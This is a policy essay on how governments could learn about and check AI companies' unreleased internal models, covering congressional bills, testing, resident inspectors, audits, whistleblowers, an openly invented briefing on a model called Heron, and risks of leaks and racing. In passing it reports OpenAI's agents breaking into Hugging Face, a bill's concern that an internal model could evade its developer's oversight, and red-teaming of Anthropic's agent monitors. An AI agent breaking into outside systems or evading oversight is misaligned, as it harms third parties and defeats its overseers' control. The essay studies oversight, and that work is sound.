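Stix and colleagues suggest that a company tell the government about its internal models in exchange for access to energy and help with security. The company would prepare a system card before using a model internally, instead of waiting for a launch. It would share the card with relevant agencies and its own staff with clearances.

Companies need enormous amounts of electricity, and the government knows more than they do about foreign spies, so it could offer help with both in exchange for early briefings. This could work without a new law, and officials would learn about a model before its engineers relied on it. But a company that already had enough power could refuse, and one that badly wanted a new power station would have a reason to exaggerate its model's importance. The government could reduce this temptation by rewarding reports that arrive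 on time and prove accurate when checked, however unimpressive the model turns out to be.

Companies also need to know that honesty will not be used against them. Under the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer could not face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, or for an error it found and corrected in good faith, but it would face penalties for knowingly false statements. Under banking law, a bank that shows its examiners a legally privileged document can still refuse to give it to someone suing the bank. An AI company with the same protection would have less reason to let its lawyers delay a report.

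Some secrets can stay at the company. A president doesn't need the training method or the exact steps of a cyberattack. Testers may need the steps, but they can examine them on the company's premises. To avoid months of delay, the government should give a few people at each company security clearances before there is anything urgent to discuss.

### What would the bills in Congress change?

Several bills would give the federal government some of this information. Most cover companies' internal use of AI models, but none would set up a system for briefing leaders.

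| Bill | What it would do about internal models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Make large developers address catastrophic risk from internal use; outside verification twice a year | Discussion draft released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Require reports on catastrophic risk from internal use; let the government suspend internal use in an emergency | Introduced on 23 July 2026; in a House committee in early September |
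| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require reports on some models that a company uses only internally | Introduced in June 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protect employees who report dangers or violations | Introduced in May 2025; supporters were urging the Senate to pass it in September 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require evaluation by the Energy Department before a system goes on the market | Introduced in 2025 |

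The FRONTIER Act derives from the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a draft of almost 300 pages. According to ArcaMax, the draft covers the risk that an internal model might get around its developer's oversight, and it would have licensed outside organisations send the results of their checks to CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft also contains whistleblower protections and would put CAISI into law. Some opposed a clause that would override some state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, calling the idea a "non-starter".

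Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill and introduced it with four colleagues (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would send reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It resembles California's law, but its definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore be much more likely to count as one. Developers would have 72 hours to report such an incident, according to Fist and colleagues.

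The duty to report on risk from internal use would apply only to developers that, over three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with investors but no customers would again be exempt from this duty, though it would still have to report incidents. Like California's law, the bill focuses on catastrophic risk and excludes lawful federal activity.

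The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and Congress would receive a copy of each, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. This power would give the Secretary a strong reason to find out what companies are using, but companies might become more reluctant to volunteer information because the Secretary could stop their research.

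The new office would be busy. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists duties that include reviewing every incident and risk report, licensing outside verifiers and advising on emergency orders. If a report on Heron had gone unread for two months, the legal duty to file it would have done little to shorten the lag.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own duties in the same area. The federal government would no longer depend on a state official to forward a report, but fewer others would be watching if the federal office were weak or slow.

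The AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to a capability trigger. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require a report on an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. That capability is the main concern of the proposals for deterring AI projects. The word "unprompted" could exclude a model that does the same research whenever an engineer asks.

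The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is stricter. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a mandatory programme for developers above a certain level of computing power, with steep daily fines. The Act's main sanction is a ban on selling an unevaluated system, so it would put less pressure on a company that planned to keep its best model to itself.

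### How could a government check what it hears?

#### Testing the model

The most direct check is to run the model. Testers can repeat the company's experiments and try others that the company did not think of. To learn what the model can do for the company's engineers, testers need the same version and tools that the engineers use, without the public product's safeguards.

Abilities that a model shows only occasionally are hard to rule out. If a model fails at a task 20 times in a row, testers can be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 14%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 failures in a row. An attacker who can run a model thousands of times might be satisfied with a 1% success rate, so 20 failures don't justify stating in a briefing that the model cannot do the task.

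Khan points out that there is no agreed test for a model's capacity to improve itself or for the danger of losing control over it. She also criticises OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. With an internal model there is no launch to wait for, so slow testing adds to the leader's lag. Three weeks is probably a reasonable limit for a preliminary result.

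#### Placing officials inside companies

Testers know only about the model that the company gives them. A government official working inside the company can notice that the engineers have moved to another model. Fist and colleagues recommend placing CAISI staff inside frontier companies, where they could learn about major research projects and internal use.

Nuclear power plants have worked this way since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. The commission normally moves inspectors to another site within seven years so they do not become too close to the people they watch.

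Even so, inspectors can miss a danger that develops slowly. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

An official at an AI company would in one respect have a harder job than one at a reactor, which stays much the same for decades and has instruments that show its temperature and pressure. An AI model can change every week, and no instrument shows whether it can break a code. The official would need access to computing records and internal test results, and the right to ask engineers which model they are currently using. With such access, the delay in learning that a new model exists could fall to a few days.

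Bank supervision may be a closer comparison. The Federal Reserve has standing teams of examiners for the largest American banks. They see confidential records, question managers and follow changes in the business throughout the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes giving each major AI developer a similar team and having separate government experts test its models. The two groups could check each other's work. The testers might find that a model had passed a danger threshold without the company responding, and the examiners might find that the company had skipped a test it was supposed to run.

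The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows the risk of relying on examiners alone. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors. The supervisors had known about many of its problems, but neither they nor the bank acted quickly enough. An examiner who finds a surprising AI model likewise needs someone senior to read the report and act on it.

Khan counts roughly five frontier companies in the United States, so two resident officials at each would mean about ten people. The cost should not be a serious obstacle. It would be much harder to find ten people who understand the models, have clearances and do not hope for a job at the company.

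#### Outside auditors

Auditors can examine more records than a small government office has time for. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to using independent evaluators, according to a notice from Americans for Responsible Innovation.

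An auditor who depends on one client may avoid upsetting it. The blueprint would therefore send developers' fees through a government fund, limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer, and have the government choose some of the auditors. The FRONTIER Act would forbid financial ties between a developer and the firm that audits its compliance. The largest developers would also need a licensed verifier that could see unredacted records at any time.

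Audits are usually too slow to keep a leader informed. If an auditor reports once a year, some of its findings will be almost a year old. Audits are mainly useful for showing whether the company's faster reports have been accurate. A developer has a reason to get its April notice right if it knows an auditor will compare the notice with the company's computing records.

#### Protected whistleblowers

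All of these checks can fail if a company hides a model completely, and an employee may then be the only source. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protection for people who report legal violations, security weaknesses or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. It might protect an engineer who believed that the government was negotiating with a rival using badly outdated information and reported this as a danger to national security, though a court could disagree.

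A government cannot rely on whistleblowers when it plans, because nobody knows when one will come forward. If only a few people use a model, as with OpenAI's research model in the summer of 2026, the company could also guess who had talked. Legal protection for whistleblowers is still worth having, because a manager who wants to hide a model must then worry that anyone who knows about it might report it.

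No single method covers everything. Resident officials can find out which models exist, testers can measure what those models do, auditors can establish whether past reports were true, and employees can reveal what the company has hidden from all three. If a government could use only two, resident officials and testers would shorten the lag the most.

### An invented briefing on Heron

A head of government may have five minutes for a briefing, so it has to fit on one page. The example below assumes that Heron's developer sent an unverified notice on 8 April and that government testers then had the model for almost three weeks. All the results and dates are invented.

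---

**FOR THE PRESIDENT, 6 MAY**

**Heron, an unreleased American AI model**

An American company has used an AI model called Heron internally since 1 April. About 300 engineers work with it. Heron is better than any public model at choosing AI experiments and may be better at attacking industrial equipment. The company has no plans to release it. This page replaces the unchecked notice of 8 April and describes the model as it was on 1 May.

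| Ability | Heron | Best public model | Who tested it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing AI experiments | Same results with half the computing power | Comparison level | Government and company | High |
| Taking over a water-treatment controller | 3 of 20 attempts | 0 of 20 attempts | Government | High that Heron can do it; low on how often |
| Helping to make biological weapons | No clear difference | Comparison level | Company only | Low |

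Heron's true success rate against the controller is probably between 3% and 38%. Its advantage over the public model could be due to chance. Testers will repeat the experiment with 200 attempts by 27 May.

**Likely pace.** Efficiency at choosing experiments has been doubling every three to six months. By early August, the company's best model could be 1.4 to 2 times as efficient as Heron. There is no reliable trend for attacks on industrial equipment.

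**A public statement to correct.** On 12 March you said that no AI model could take over water-treatment equipment. Please do not repeat this.

**What not to infer**

- **The United States cannot necessarily use Heron against a rival's water supply.** Testers gave Heron a map of the network and nobody defended it. The armed forces do not have access to the model.
- **These figures do not show America's lead over China.** They compare Heron with public models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.
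- **Heron may not be the strongest American model.** This page covers one company.
- **AI research is not necessarily moving twice as fast.** Choosing experiments is only part of the work, and running them still takes time.

**Next update:** 6 June, or within four working days of a material change.

**Also briefed:** the vice president, the national security adviser and the director of CAISI.

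## Could telling leaders more do harm?

The one-page briefing on Heron would also interest foreign spies and anyone who trades the developer's shares. A president could use it to control the company or press a rival harder.

### Leaks and theft

Trump administration officials have argued that each new user of a powerful model adds risk. In spring 2026, about 50 organisations had early access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials opposed this for security reasons. A week earlier, Anthropic had admitted it was investigating possible unauthorised access to the model. The same reasoning applies to information about models, since a spy can bribe or hack anyone who has read it.

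The US government also has a poor record of protecting large collections of secrets. In 2015 it announced that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, whose department now houses CAISI. If the government kept a file describing every company's internal models, a foreign intelligence service could steal that file instead of breaking into each company separately.

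How much a briefing adds to the risk depends on how many people already know. If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance per year of leaking it or having it stolen, the chance of at least one leak in a year among Heron's 300 engineers is already about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Telling ten officials raises it to about 96%. But an engineer can give away only one company's model, whereas an official with the combined file can give away all of them. The chance that the combined file leaks in a year is about 10% with ten readers and 63% with a hundred.

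Limiting what the file contains would reduce the damage from a theft. A rival that steals a one-page description still doesn't have the model, the training method or the steps of an attack. The government can also keep each company's file separately, on paper or on computers with no network connection. Secrets may not be safe at a company either. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and that the company had not told the FBI.

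The leader needs to know where American models are ahead, so these limits cannot remove that fact, even though it is the most sensitive one. A rival that read the page on Heron would know to inspect the controllers in its own water-treatment plants, and might decide it was time to sabotage Heron's developer. Somebody also has to read all the separate files to tell the president which company is ahead, and that person's notes will combine information from all of them.

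### Political control

Officials who know about a model before its launch can influence who gets it. Until 2026 American companies chose their own early customers. Over about three months that spring and summer, the White House and the Commerce Department took over part of that choice.

According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Officials seem to have worried that the model might reach the wrong people, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

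On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says a letter barred all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. According to the research firm Gartner, cited in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

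The Commerce Department let a small group of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The dispute was about released models, but these promises gave the government a claim to information about later ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises.

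OpenAI's experience is more worrying for a company considering whether to brief officials early. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed the model at the White House in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect to need government approval for each customer. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model to about 20 approved companies. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, which officials knew partly because OpenAI had shown them the model.

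OpenAI might have fared worse if it had stayed silent. Customers waited 12 days for officials to clear a broad launch of GPT-5.6, while Fable's existing customers lost access to the model for 19 days. But Anthropic had also let the government test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of when the government intervenes than about whether candour helps a company.

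In July CNBC reported that the White House would decide which companies could use new models early, through Gold Eagle, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of that report, quotes a White House official who denied this and said that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That denial is hard to reconcile with the 28 withheld messages that told companies which partners could have early access.

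#### The argument over informal licensing

Transformer reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the early intervention over Mythos "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A licensing regime requires companies to get permission before selling a product. The government expressly declined to create one in its June order on frontier models, but a company that has watched it shut down a competitor's product may treat a government request as mandatory.

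Some critics object to advance permission in principle. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. Wayne Crews, in CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, praised the order for rejecting licences but noted the government's growing role in selecting trusted partners. Ten days before the Fable ban, Kristian Stout warned more specifically, in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), that voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping that favoured established companies and gave future administrations too much leverage over developers.

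The left-leaning Center for American Progress fears the current administration more than future ones. In its report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner imagines the president secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. The president could also hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or demand changes to what a model tells its users. Conner does not allege that any of this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it while the rules remain secret. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) still listed who had access to the framework among the things the public did not know.

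Shakeel Hashim argues in Transformer that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy capabilities that matter to national security. If a model can break into power grids, its maker's choice of customers affects people who never agreed to the risk. But Hashim considers improvised requests a very poor way to share that decision, because the White House had no specific legal power to block a model and no fixed threshold for doing so.

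The two camps agree more than their language suggests. On the day it lost access to its own products, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Just Security argues that the June order's cyber benchmark lays a foundation for mandatory review. The European Union's AI Act is already closer to what they describe. RUSI contrasts the American order's classified threshold with the Act's published articles, which give officials the power to request information and evaluate models. Thierer's and Crews's objection to advance permission would apply even under a good statute.

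#### Does less knowledge mean less control?

The Fable ban suggests that keeping officials ignorant would not protect companies. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow way around the model's safeguards. If that is right, officials shut down a product based on very little information, and a better briefing might have changed their minds.

Briefings about purely internal models also give the government less opportunity for this kind of control, because there are no customers for it to choose. Congress could bar the office that receives the briefings from using them in decisions about releases.

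However, such a wall could not separate the president from the president's own powers, because the president most needs the briefing and can also direct the commerce secretary to issue an export control order. A president who knows what each company plans to launch next can do more with that power than one who learns about products from the news. RUSI adds that companies negotiating with the government one at a time have little leverage, and that a shared standard for access would make it easier for them to refuse improper requests.

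Control can do harm abroad too. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch". Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models, especially those that anyone can download, would be an attractive back-up for some uses. A leader who restricts a model to preserve an American advantage may therefore help Chinese companies win customers.

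### Distorted information

There is some evidence on whether companies exaggerate or play things down when they talk to Washington. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, blames Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the government's heavier scrutiny. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

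If this was salesmanship, it backfired, because officials soon tried to limit sales of the model. Fearon's theory suggests giving more weight to a claim that hurts the speaker's own interests. The claim also had some independent support. Transformer relays a report that NSA staff who tested Mythos were impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws. But a reputation for danger can also attract customers. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes trusted-partner status as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

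A sincere warning can also overstate the danger. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early predecessor of its current models, because it feared people would use it for disinformation. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. An official briefed in February would have heard about a danger that had not materialised by then.

Evidence that companies understate their models' abilities is harder to find, as one would expect if they did it well. When OpenAI was seeking a wider launch for GPT-5.6, its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI admitted that such tests cannot capture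 every way of using a model. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A different model did most of the damage, so the break-in does not show that OpenAI had misdescribed GPT-5.6, but it does show that one model's test results should give officials little reassurance about what else a company has.

Officials can also misread accurate results, and the Fable ban may be an example. According to Anthropic, the supposed bypass was a request to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. If so, banning Fable removed almost none of the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right. Officials could have settled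 much of the matter by testing an older model on the same code.

Even a good test can mislead someone who forgets how rare the danger is. Suppose that 10 of 200 new models are truly dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. It flags 9 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so a flagged model has only a 32% chance of being dangerous. A leader who hears that the test is "90% accurate" will probably assume the chance is much higher. If a second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first test's, a model that both tests flag has an 81% chance of being dangerous.

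Comparisons with older models and repeated tests can correct many honest mistakes. They help less when an official has already made up their mind about a company. Transformer notes that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" that spring. An official with that view may dismiss an alarming result from Anthropic as a sales pitch and a reassuring one as a cover-up.

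### Racing and temptation

A briefing might do harm even without leaks, abuse or error. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes the case for this with a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − *s*. In the model, the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

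Teams that learn their own capability can become less careful. Suppose two teams have capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability *c*, both choose a level of care *s* = ½, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each learns only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/2. The strongest possible team is then as careful as before, and every weaker team is less careful. The winner's capability averages ⅔, so its care averages ⅓ and the risk rises to 67%.

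The calculation leaves out some of what a real leader could do with the information, such as agreeing to slow down or fixing a safety problem. It also assumes that both teams get the information at the same time, whereas a briefing may inform only one leader.

Learning of a lead has changed a president's behaviour before. In July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, Truman received a full report on the first atomic test. According to Stimson's diary, Winston Churchill said Truman was "a changed man" afterwards and bossed the whole meeting. Some of Trump's officials already describe AI in ways that would encourage a leader to press an advantage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in spring 2026 that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", as Transformer reports.

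Leaders can also race because they do not know that they are ahead, though knowing does not always restrain them. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and they demanded a rapid build-up. Photographs from U-2 spy planes helped President Eisenhower resist much of the pressure. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a handful of such missiles. The Kennedy administration kept building anyway, and that October it publicly announced American superiority. Some historians think the announcement was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the following year.

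The AI race may have had a small missile gap in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July, and the model performed almost as well as Fable and GPT-5.6. In a post quoted by ChinaTechNews, Sacks called this "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race". He argued that rules were slowing American companies down. But by 19 July, OpenAI was testing a model from its next family, Astra. Someone who knew about that model might have seen less reason to hurry, although Moonshot may also have had a stronger internal model.

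#### Would it be safer not to know?

In theory, ignorance can help keep the peace. Two leaders who are both unaware of a new model may reach a deal that a secret briefing to one of them would prevent. Schelling observed that a negotiator can gain from being unable to receive messages, since a threat has no effect on someone who never hears it. But this works only if the other side knows the message has not arrived.

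A foreign government would have little reason to believe that an American president knows nothing about American AI. It can read in the press that OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month and that the NSA decides which models count as dangerous. The companies could also end the president's ignorance at any time by publishing what an internal model has done, as they did with mathematical proofs in late 2026.

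If a rival stole the president's secret briefing, the theft might even restore a deal that the briefing had prevented. The rival would know the same facts as the president, and it might trust a stolen document more than anything American diplomats told it. But it might also suspect that American intelligence had planted the document, or respond with sabotage instead of a better offer.

If a leader would use any lead in AI to threaten other countries, telling that leader less may be safer for as long as the secret lasts. But neither Congress nor a company can reliably predict which leaders would do this, and withholding briefings would also deprive a cautious president of evidence that the country has enough of a lead to slow down.
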